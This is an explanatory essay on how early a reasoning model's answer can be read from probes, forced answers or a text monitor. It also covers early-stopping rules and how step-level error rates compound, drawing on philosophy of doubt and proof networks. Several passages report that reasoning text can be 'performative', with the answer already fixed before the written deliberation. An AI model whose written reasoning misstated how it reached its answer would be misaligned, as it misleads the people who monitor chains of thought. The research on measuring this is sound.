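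The remaining method uses only the text, which makes it the closest of the three to what a person reading along can do. A second language model, the monitor, reads the question and the unfinished chain and names the answer the first model has reached. Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor and let it reply "N/A" if the text did not yet point to an answer, to make it less likely to solve the problem itself.

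### Answers that show before the working

Boppana and colleagues compared all three methods on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. Both models answered four-option questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

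On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain, with zero meaning the same rate. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two tests differed much less.

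One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On another question, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe at first favoured an answer that would have been right in an older version of the language. At the 38th step the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the written answer and the probe's reading both changed.

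In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux runs, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 per cent throughout. These runs averaged 0.020 moments of backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration per step, against 0.045 in the others. Such moments are therefore some evidence that the answer really was undecided. They are a poor guide to when it changed, because the timing varied between models and tests and with how the researchers defined a change.

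Decisions about actions can be detected equally early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could predict if a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine, or reply without one. They used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. Before the first token of reasoning, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dropped at about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

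Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried to change the decision by adding the "tool" direction to the activations or subtracting it. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether they added or subtracted the direction. Using an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with the "tool" direction added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. This is good evidence that the direction influences the decision, but weaker evidence that the decision was fixed before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept altering the activations while the model wrote.

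Cox and colleagues worked with five small models that had learnt to follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning. On 500 test questions per task, their probes read the answer before any reasoning with these results:

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 |
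| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the clues? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

In one anachronism question, a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. A probe could do very well on these questions by picking up a general sense that something is impossible, and Cox and colleagues interpret their probes similarly. They also replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed between 52 and 78 per cent of their answers on anachronisms. The models could usually answer without the reasoning, but "committed" is too strong a word for those answers because reasoning could still overturn them.

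### How much of the chain comes after the answer

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 per cent of cases. That figure is an average across four kinds of task with very different results. The table excludes brief flips and counts only lasting changes.

| Task | Runs with no lasting change | Share of reasoning after the last lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four options | 67% | 43% |
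| Give a number | 24% | 52% |
| Write a search query | 63% | 45% |
| Choose a tool | 99% | 57% |

The choice of tool almost never changed, but about three-quarters of the numerical answers did. A judge who relied on the 32 per cent figure would expect the wrong thing in both cases.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that between 41 and 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. They tested five models on five sets of mathematics and science problems, so their result is broader than one from a single small model. But they counted from the first trial answer that matched the final one, even if the model later left that answer and returned to it. If the trial answers were C, B, D, C, C, they would start counting at the first C, while Datta and colleagues would start at the second. Some of the 41 to 52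 per cent therefore includes reasoning produced while the answer was still changing.

Either count requires hindsight, since nobody can tell during a run that the latest change will be the last. Boppana and colleagues tried a rule that works in real time, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. On MMLU-Redux, a 95 per cent threshold saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80 per cent threshold saved half the tokens and again kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer, though it may still help a reader who wants to check the answer.

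### Answers that depend on the working

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found the opposite for grade-school arithmetic, where fewer than 5 per cent of answers showed early commitment while the model was writing. This fits with the models' poor results when they answered from the question alone, solving between 0 and 30 per cent of the problems, depending on the model. If a model can't yet produce the answer, there may be nothing for a probe to find.

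Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found both patterns inside one small model, Gemma-3-4B-it. They used two "lenses", which translate the activations at a middle layer into the words that they would lead the model to write. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it above every other word at some point before the reasoning began. Among the 258 questions that the model went on to answer correctly, the results depended heavily on the type of question:

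- For single facts, the answer was readable in 89 to 92 per cent of cases.
- For deductions and for keeping track of changing situations, the figure was 53 to 63 per cent.
- For questions that combine two facts, such as the capital of the country where a celebrity was born, it was 39 to 43 per cent.
- For puzzles about putting objects in order, it was 5 to 7 per cent.

A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5 per cent of cases, except on the ordering puzzles, where it ranked first in 16 to 20 per cent. On those puzzles, the lenses were, if anything, more likely to show a wrong answer than the right one.

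An answer can be readable without the model using it. Zahedi and colleagues showed this with prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The word "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. When they replaced the state with another at the city's name, the model gave the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 trials. The same replacement at the last word worked in at most 8 per cent. They did not run this test on the answers that were readable before the reasoning, so nobody knows how many of those the model relied on.

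### Why some answers show early and others late

The amount of computation a question needs seems to matter most. Gemma-3-4B-it has 34 layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in a row before it must write a token. That is enough to look up a fact, but for a longer calculation the model has to write out intermediate results and continue from them. This would explain the results on ordering puzzles and arithmetic, the difference between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, and the weak probe results on logic. It isn't the whole explanation, because answers to deduction and situation-tracking questions were readable more often than answers to questions that combined only two facts.

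How early a model has an answer also depends on the answer's form. A model that leans slightly towards "yes" on a yes-or-no question already has a trial answer, which has a good chance of matching its final one. With four options, even a blind guess will match a quarter of the time. But on a numerical question, a slight leaning towards "a fairly large number" doesn't give a specific answer such as 408. When Datta and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 on numerical ones. Studies that use only multiple-choice questions, like that of Boppana and colleagues, will therefore tend to find more early answers than studies of calculation.

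Evidence is mixed on whether a model's size affects how early its answer can be read. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer earlier in the full DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. This may be because larger models store more facts and so have less to work out. But the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and the full model was also trained differently. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size.

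Training a model to reason at length may delay when its answer is determined. When Cox and colleagues repeated their test on the 20-billion-parameter reasoning model GPT-OSS, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the activations towards the other answer had almost no effect. This was only one model, but it suggests that results from ordinary chat models may not carry over to reasoning models.

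There is also a problem with forced answers as a method. Garcia gave models finished solutions to arithmetic problems, after corrupting the working, the last line ("The answer is ..."), or both. These are the shares of 300 problems that Qwen 2.5-3B then answered correctly:

| | Right answer in the last line | Wrong answer in the last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted working | 95% | 2% |

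The last line mattered much more than the working. In similar tests with correct working and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1 per cent of the time. If a small model's chain already contains a provisional answer, a forced answer may just copy it, so a row of identical trial answers can look like a settled conclusion when it isn't one. Probes that read the whole chain so far could pick up the same line. Readings taken before the reasoning starts don't have this problem, since there is no provisional answer to copy.

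### A settled answer can be wrong

All these methods forecast the model's answer, which may be wrong. Datta and colleagues tested a model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-level questions. The model answered only 5.2 per cent of them correctly, yet its trial answer never changed on 39.2 per cent. Even if every correct answer was among those that never changed, at least about 87 per cent of the unchanging answers were wrong.

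Min and colleagues tested two common signs that a model is ready to answer. One is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens in its trial answer. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The other sign is that the model gives the same trial answer several times in a row. They went through finished chains, found where each sign would first have stopped the model, and checked the trial answer at that point.

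Stopping at the first trial answer with a confidence above 95 per cent gave a wrong answer 44 per cent of the time. Stopping after three identical answers gave a wrong answer 64 per cent of the time, rising to 83 per cent for one model on competition mathematics. The full chain would have corrected about 42 per cent of the errors from the confidence rule and about 55 per cent of those from the repetition rule. Roughly a fifth of the confidence stops and a third of the repetition stops would therefore have missed a correct answer that the model would have reached by continuing.

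Min and colleagues tried stricter rules, raising the confidence threshold and requiring up to eight identical answers in a row, but found no setting that was both reasonably safe and worth using. They did better by also checking whether each new step added anything to the one before. Their program checked whether to stop mainly when the text had begun to repeat itself, and it then also required a confident and stable answer. This saved 26 per cent of the tokens on average without lowering accuracy. A person can often judge from the text whether the reasoning is still making progress.

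The probes in *Reasoning Theater* look much more trustworthy than this because their confidence was well calibrated. But they had learnt to predict the model's answer, and they can do that well even if the model is often wrong. Suppose a calibrated probe gives 95 per cent to B, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time when it answers B on such questions. The chance that the run ends in B and B is correct is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67 per cent. B might also be correct in some of the 5 per cent of runs that end in another answer, so the total chance that B is correct is between about 67 and 72 per cent. A judge who reads the probe's 95 per cent as the chance that B is correct is badly overconfident.

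A model's own statement of confidence can mislead in the same way. *Last Step Matters* reports that mean confidence halfway through was 77 per cent, while only 31 per cent of the attempts succeeded. More reasoning doesn't reliably narrow such a gap. In *Beyond Calibration*, one model's calibration on logic got worse after it had reasoned. Work on entropy trajectories, which track how spread out a model's possible answers are at each step, has found that step-level calibration worsens along the chain. Garcia's experiment suggests one possible reason. Once the text contains a definite answer, a model may give that answer a high probability because it has already been stated, whether or not the working supports it.

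CALIBER treats confidence before reasoning and confidence after it as separate quantities, which helps because they measure different things. The first is a forecast of whether the model can solve this sort of question, while the second is the model's assessment of a particular answer it has just argued for. If its confidence rises from 40 to 95 per cent, the model may have found a proof, or it may have become convinced of a wrong answer. To know how far to trust the new figure, a judge needs a record of how often answers were correct after similar rises.

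### Judging from half a chain

People who use a commercial model normally can't see its activations, so, like the monitor, they will often be the last to predict its answer. They can still ask the same question again and request an immediate answer. If the question calls for recall or a yes or no, the immediate answer will often match the one the model gives after several pages of reasoning. When it does, those pages may still contain facts and arguments that a reader can check, but their length alone is no reason to be more confident in the answer.

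An early answer to a calculation deserves little weight, and cutting the run short to save time may well lose the correct result. Running the model several times shows how much its answers vary. Wide disagreement is a good reason for doubt, but agreement is less informative because the model can make the same mistake in every run.

Sometimes the most useful parts of a half-finished chain are the results it already contains. Suppose a model is counting the primes below a million and has written that there are 1,230 below 10,000. The correct figure is 1,229, and the model has probably counted 1 as a prime. The judge still can't name the final answer, but can predict that it will be wrong unless the model finds this mistake or makes another that cancels it.

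## Turning confidence in the steps into confidence in the conclusion

When each step of a finished chain is known to be 99.5 per cent reliable, most chains warrant less than 99.5 per cent confidence in the conclusion. How much less depends on how the errors are distributed, which can't be worked out from the per-step figure, and on how often a chain with a mistake in it still reaches the right conclusion.

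### Forty steps at half a per cent each

Take a chain of 40 steps from premises that are certainly true, where each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of error. (The rate is only an illustration, since measured rates vary a great deal with the model and the task.) Imagine that a system produces 1,000 such chains. Each of the 40 steps goes wrong in five of them, which makes 200 errors in all. The number of sound chains depends on where those 200 errors fall:

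- If no chain has more than one error, the errors spoil 200 chains and 800 are sound.
- If the errors are independent, so that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, about 818 chains are sound. About 165 have one error and 17 have more.
- If all the errors fall in the same five chains, which are then wrong at every step, 995 chains are sound.

If each of 40 steps has a 0.005 chance of error, the whole chain is sound with a probability between 0.80 and 0.995, however the errors are related. For n steps with an error chance of e each, these bounds are 1 − ne and 1 − e. The lower bound follows because the chance that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of the steps' separate error chances. The whole chain also can't be right more often than any single step, which gives the upper bound. If the errors are independent, the probability is (1 − e)ⁿ,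 which here is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 0.818.

The same step rate is therefore compatible with failure in anywhere from 0.5 to 20 per cent of chains, a factor of 40. The range widens for longer chains, and at 200 steps the lower bound on the probability that a chain is sound reaches zero. At 400 steps, that probability is 0.13 if the steps are independent, but the upper bound is still 0.995, so someone who knows only the step rate knows almost nothing about whether the chain is sound.

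Errors in real reasoning often have a common cause. A system that misreads a symbol can go wrong wherever the symbol appears. Suppose a misreading ruins every step in 0.4 per cent of chains, and that in the rest each step fails independently about 0.1 per cent of the time. Each step still fails 0.5 per cent of the time overall, but a 40-step chain is now sound with a probability of about 0.96. Clustered errors are also easier to find. If every step in a chain is wrong, checking any one of them exposes the problem, whereas if only one step in 40 is wrong, checking one at random will miss it 39 times out of 40.

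A tester can avoid the problem of dependence by measuring step reliability in the strict sense, which is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying these figures for all 40 steps gives the exact probability of a sound chain, because the chance of A and B together is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. If the strict error rate is 0.5 per cent at every step, the probability is 0.818, without assuming independence. The wide range applies to the plain rate, which a tester gets by counting errors at each step across all chains, including those that had already gone wrong. The two rates can differ greatly. In the case of the five ruined chains, the strict error rate is 0.5 per cent at the first step and zero at the other 39, since any chain whose first step is right is right throughout. A judge who receives a step rate should therefore ask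 which steps the tester counted.

### True conclusions from broken chains

The false premise that every odd number above 1 is prime leads to the false conclusion that 9 is prime, but also to the true conclusion that 7 is. An unsound chain can therefore end at the truth, and the probability of a conclusion C has two parts:

P(C) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × P(C given unsound)

The first part needs no multiplier because a sound chain always has a true conclusion. For the 40-step chain the formula gives these values:

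| Probability that the chain is sound | C true in 5% of unsound chains | C true in 50% | C true in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (errors never coincide) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.818 (errors independent) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.995 (errors always coincide) | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |

Which column applies depends mostly on the kind of conclusion. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a broken chain will seldom reach the right one, and even 5 per cent may be too high. On a yes-or-no question, a broken chain might be right about half the time. The 90 per cent column suits a statement that experts already believed for other reasons, or a type of argument in which most slips are harmless.

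The argument raises confidence least in the last column, even though the final figure there, 0.98, is the highest. If a broken chain leaves the judge with their earlier opinion, someone who started 90 per cent confident moves up by eight percentage points, whereas someone who started at 5 per cent moves up by 78. This assumes that the judge still trusts the steps as much after seeing the conclusion, but an implausible conclusion can itself be evidence that one of the steps was wrong.

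### When the doubt is larger than the answer

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separated the reliability of an argument from the probability of its conclusion in order to assess very small risks of very large disasters. A safety report typically ends with a probability rather than a flat statement, so their formula has one more factor. With X for the disaster, it is:

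P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

When a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the risk only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

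A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only errors that are both serious and noticed.

One of their examples is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. The analysis used the rate of natural collisions in space to argue, in about 30 steps, that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

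The argument did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion seems to be true even though the reasoning behind it was flawed.

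The weak point of this method is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X given unsound). A physicist could fairly object that it must be minute, because an error in a safety report doesn't create any mechanism for destroying the planet. Ord and colleagues worked out how small it would have to be for their main test case, the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X given unsound) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The physicist may well have one, but somebody would have to judge its reliability too.

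Independent arguments reduce the doubt. There were three in the collider's safety report, and each matters only if the ones before it fail. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. The third was that stable neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

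A mathematical proof is an extreme case because a sound proof makes its conclusion certain, so the only doubt left is whether the proof is sound. Gwern infers in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that the error rate of proofs sets an upper limit on how confident anyone can be of anything. That seems too strong, since a statement can have several independent proofs, or a proof and much other evidence.

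### Hume's vanishing confidence

The worry that long reasoning weakens belief dates back at least to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume observed that the rules of mathematics are certain but people misapply them. Anyone's confidence in a proof must therefore rest partly on how often their reasoning has been right before, and "all knowledge degenerates into probability." His example was a merchant's accounts. Nobody claims to be certain of the total of a very long column of figures, but the total comes from a series of additions of two numbers, and it would be certain if each addition were. Hume concluded that even a single small addition is no more than highly probable. His argument reverses the 40-step calculation by inferring slight doubt about each step from doubt about the total.

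Hume then argued that someone who has estimated their own reliability may have made that estimate badly, so they must allow for error in it, then for error in the allowance, and so on without end. Each new doubt weakens the original belief, and he concluded that by the rules of logic nothing of it would survive. He didn't think anyone could actually reach this state. Nature compels people to judge as it compels them to breathe, and after one or two rounds of such reflection the mind is strained and further doubts have little effect. He took this to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning.

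Philosophers have criticized the argument harshly. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's verdict that it was among the worst ever to impose itself on a man of genius. It has at least two mathematical faults. One is the false claim that an endless series of reductions must bring any finite quantity to zero. The product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … never falls below 0.89, because the reductions shrink fast enough.

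The more serious fault is that multiplying the probabilities counts a conclusion as false whenever a judgement about one's reliability is wrong. The sound/unsound formula corrects this by including the cases where the conclusion is true anyway. Suppose that each judgement has a 95 per cent chance of being right if the judgement above it is right, and a 60 per cent chance if the judgement above it is wrong. Multiplying 0.95 by itself gives 0.60 after ten levels and less than 0.01 after a hundred. Including the cases where the higher judgement is wrong gives 0.95, 0.933, 0.926, 0.924 and so on, which settles at about 0.923. Each further level changes the figure by about a third as much as the one before it.

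In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican raises the more basic objection that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep repeating the doubt. This seems right in practice. A tester who has found an error rate of 0.5 per cent in thousands of checked steps has already allowed for fallibility, and needs a specific reason to revise that figure, such as learning that the test problems were unusually easy. The argument does not appear in Hume's later work, and in his *Oxford Lectures on David Hume* Millican (2025) suggests that Hume may have realised that it failed.

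Checking a chain of reasoning can make its conclusion more reliable even though checking adds steps. Most people who write about fallible reasoning accept that every extra step adds to the chance of error, and consulting an expert, filling a gap and rereading a proof all add steps. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, points out that on this view nobody could become more reliable by taking more trouble. The puzzle arises from treating a check as another step that the conclusion depends on. A mistake in checking does no harm if the chain is sound and still passes. Suppose a checker passes every sound chain and catches 80 per cent of the broken ones. Of 1,000 chains whose steps fail independently, about 818 sound ones and 36 broken ones pass, so a chain that has passed is sound with a probability of about 0.96, up from 0.818.

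Hume knew that checking helps. He noted that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he runs over it, and more confident still when his friends approve it. He added that merchants don't rely on the accountant's skill alone, because the way they set out their accounts gives them more security than that skill could.

### An author who believes every sentence but not the book

Careful authors often admit in a preface that their book must contain mistakes. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) pointed out that this commits them to beliefs that cannot all be true. The author believes each statement in the book, or would have left it out. But readers found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author also has good reason to believe that at least one statement in the new one is false. Both attitudes seem rational, since if a book contains 1,000 statements, each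 independently 99.5 per cent likely to be true, the chance that it has no errors is below 1 per cent.

Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the set of them is not. He admitted an unwelcome consequence of this view: the author has to change some belief to make the set rational, although no particular belief is at fault. Many philosophers prefer to give up the idea that logic governs plain yes-or-no belief. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place* defends the view that logic constrains degrees of confidence instead, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The author can then be 99.5 per cent confident of each statement and less than 1 per cent confident of all of them together without any conflict.

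This answer conflicts with the usual assumption that deduction is a safe way to extend what we believe. A precise version of that assumption is the principle called closure, which holds that if someone has justified beliefs, and competently deduces a further statement from them while keeping those beliefs justified, then belief in the further statement is justified too. The preface is a counterexample, since the author could competently join all the statements with "and" but would not be justified in believing the result. Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* gives another, a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner. The belief that any given ticket will lose has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, but the conclusion that they will all lose is certainly false. The raffle also shows that the lower bound on a chain can actually be reached. Only one ticket can win, so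 the errors never coincide, and 1,000 chances of 0.1 per cent add up to certainty that one of the beliefs is wrong.

Some defenders of closure reply that statistics alone never justify the belief that a ticket will lose. This reply doesn't help with the preface paradox, where the author has ordinary evidence for every statement. Timothy Williamson protects closure for knowledge by treating knowledge as infallible, so that what a person knows carries no risk of error that could add up. *Epistemic closure under deductive inference* (2013) argues that this view allows simple inferences to extend knowledge, but that infallibility creates formidable difficulties.

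A weaker principle covers only deductions from a single premise. It looks much safer, because if q follows from p, then q is at least as probable as p. Schechter objects that a thinker who starts from one justified belief and makes an enormously long series of simple deductions should suspect a mistake somewhere, and so should not believe the conclusion, even if every deduction is correct. Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) likewise argues that single-premise deduction accumulates risk, so philosophers must either reject both principles or revise both.

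The main reply is that the thinker has confused doubt about being justified with a lack of justification. Doubts about one's own performance may undermine the belief that one is justified, but on this view they do not affect the justification for the conclusion if the steps were in fact correct. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether "justified" should work like that. But the reply is of little use to someone deciding whether to believe a machine's answer. Even if the 818 sound chains justify their conclusions, that person cannot tell whether the chain in hand is one of them.

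### Proofs as networks

If each step has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of error, a straight chain of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) start from this figure in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*. Many proofs are far longer when written out in full, and even the mathematician Henri Poincaré said he could not add without making mistakes. Yet mathematicians are extremely confident of well-known theorems. Viteri and DeDeo attribute this confidence to two features that a straight chain lacks. First, a proof refers back to earlier claims repeatedly, so there are usually many paths between any two of its claims. Second, readers reason in both directions. They believe a claim partly because of what supports it and partly, through abduction, because what follows from it looks right.

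*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes a formula for how much a second path can help. Suppose the 40 steps form two separate arguments of 20 steps, each enough to establish the conclusion on its own. If errors are independent, each argument fails with a probability of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 0.095, and both fail with a probability of 0.095², or about 0.009. The probability that at least one argument is sound is therefore 0.991, compared with 0.818 for the single chain.

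Viteri and DeDeo model a reader who marks every claim in a proof as true or false and keeps revising the marks. Their model comes from physics, where the Ising model describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. It works as follows:

1. Each claim starts with a 75 per cent chance of being marked true, which represents a mildly charitable reader.
2. The reader picks a claim and looks at its neighbours, meaning the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it.
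3. If switching the mark would bring the claim into line with most of its neighbours, the reader switches it. Otherwise the reader switches it only with some probability, which is smaller the more neighbours already agree and the more reliable the links are.
4. The reader repeats this until each claim has had about ten visits on average. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time for which it is marked true.

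A number β sets the strength of the links, and the error rate of a single inference is 1/(1 + e^(2β)). At an error rate of 10 per cent, one neighbour marked true gives odds of 9 to 1 that the claim is true. Two neighbours marked true give odds of 81 to 1, and one marked true with one marked false leaves the odds even.

Along a single chain of claims, influence fades with distance. If the reader fully believes the first claim and the error rate is 0.5 per cent, belief in a claim 40 links away is 0.83, and sinks towards 0.5 as the chain gets longer. In a network, extra paths can make up for this loss. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a path of ten links transmits only about a tenth as much influence as a direct link, but ten separate paths of that length together transmit about as much as a direct link. If the number of paths grows with distance as fast as each path weakens, a belief in one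 part of a proof can affect all the rest. The model then has a phase transition, a sudden change in the whole system like the freezing of water, which never happens in a single chain.

To see whether real proofs have the right structure, Viteri and DeDeo extracted the networks of 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof assistant. The theorems range from Pythagoras's to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. They added five networks from human texts, namely Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, an algebra textbook, a recent research paper and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Coq version of Euclid has 174,597 claims, nearly 400 for each of the 475 numbered claims in the Greek text. In almost all the networks, most claims support few others, but a small number are used throughout and create many of the extra paths.

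The jump in belief came at an error rate of roughly 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, belief in the final theorem was above 0.99 for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs and above 0.999 for 21 of them, so most of the theorems were more credible than any single inference in their proofs. The proof that the real numbers are uncountable has 14,574 claims in its network. A straight chain of that length would have about a one in 10⁶⁴ chance of being sound, but belief in the theorem is 0.996 in the model.

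The networks also fall into modules, groups of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest. A reader can become sure of one module while still doubting others, and a doubt that starts in one module tends to stay there. Viteri and DeDeo connect this with the distinction mathematicians make between small local errors, which a specialist can usually repair, and errors that invalidate a whole proof. They expect the second kind at the bottlenecks where two modules meet, so a judge with limited time might sensibly look there first.

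Confidence in deductive and abductive reasoning has to be roughly in balance. For the four-colour theorem, with the deductive error rate held at 10 per cent, belief in the theorem rises at first as the abductive error rate falls. It starts to drop when the abductive error rate is around 1 per cent, and by 0.01 per cent it is back below 90 per cent. A reader who trusts intuition that much and briefly doubts the theorem will come to doubt everything it rests on, and the axioms have too little influence to correct this. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox.

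### Whether such confidence is earned

Viteri and DeDeo present their model as an account of how people come to believe proofs, not of when they should. They accept that a proof with a logical error could have many plausible consequences and so lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". All the Coq proofs in their sample had passed a mechanical check. Testing whether invalid proofs have a different structure would require a comparable collection of them, which Viteri and DeDeo did not have.

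One reason for caution is that disbelief spreads through the model as easily as belief. A network that makes a charitable reader nearly certain of a conclusion would make a sufficiently hostile reader nearly certain that it is false. The links amplify the reader's initial inclination, and nothing in the simulation checks whether a claim is true. Another reason is that the results depend on how an author writes. Wiles wrote for experts and didn't cite common lemmas every time he used them. This is part of why belief in Fermat's Last Theorem reached only 0.941 at a 1 per cent error rate, and it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

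The confidence is better founded when the paths carry separate evidence. A lemma may have held up in a hundred numerical tests, or mathematicians may have relied on it for decades in work where an error would have shown. If a new argument implies such a lemma, the argument becomes somewhat more credible. But if the only reason to believe the lemma is that it fits the theorem, and the only reason to believe the theorem is that it follows from the lemma, their agreement is not evidence for either.

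Counting paths can also mislead because a claim in logic that depends on two others normally needs both, whereas the model lets either one raise belief in the claim even if the other is false. Suppose a conclusion requires two lemmas, each with a 20-step proof. A diagram would show two branches meeting at the conclusion, just as it would for two separate 20-step proofs of the conclusion. But an error in either lemma's branch breaks the argument, so if errors are independent, the probability that it is sound is 0.818, the same as for the straight chain, rather than the 0.991 for two separate proofs. A judge can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the conclusion would still stand if one branch were wrong.

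## Measuring how errors build up over many steps

The 40-step example assumed an error rate of half a per cent per step. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how often language models go wrong on long tasks, in one case over more than a million steps. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps overestimated the overall success rate in some of these tests and underestimated it in others.

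### LeCun's argument

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models that write one token at a time cannot be reliable over long answers. In his thread on the subject, reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, each token has a chance e of leaving the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training can make e smaller, but LeCun thought only a different kind of model could remove the problem.

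Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with a per-token error rate e of 1 per cent, the chance of a wholly correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1 per cent, it halves about every 700. Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

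The assumption about recovery probably matters most. Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per question and answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. By LeCun's formula, only about one token in 95,000 could be wrong. Chains of thought often contain far more mistakes than that, which the model notices and corrects a few lines later. One can keep the formula by defining e as the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects. But then counting wrong tokens doesn't measure e, and there is little reason to expect e to stay constant throughout an answer.

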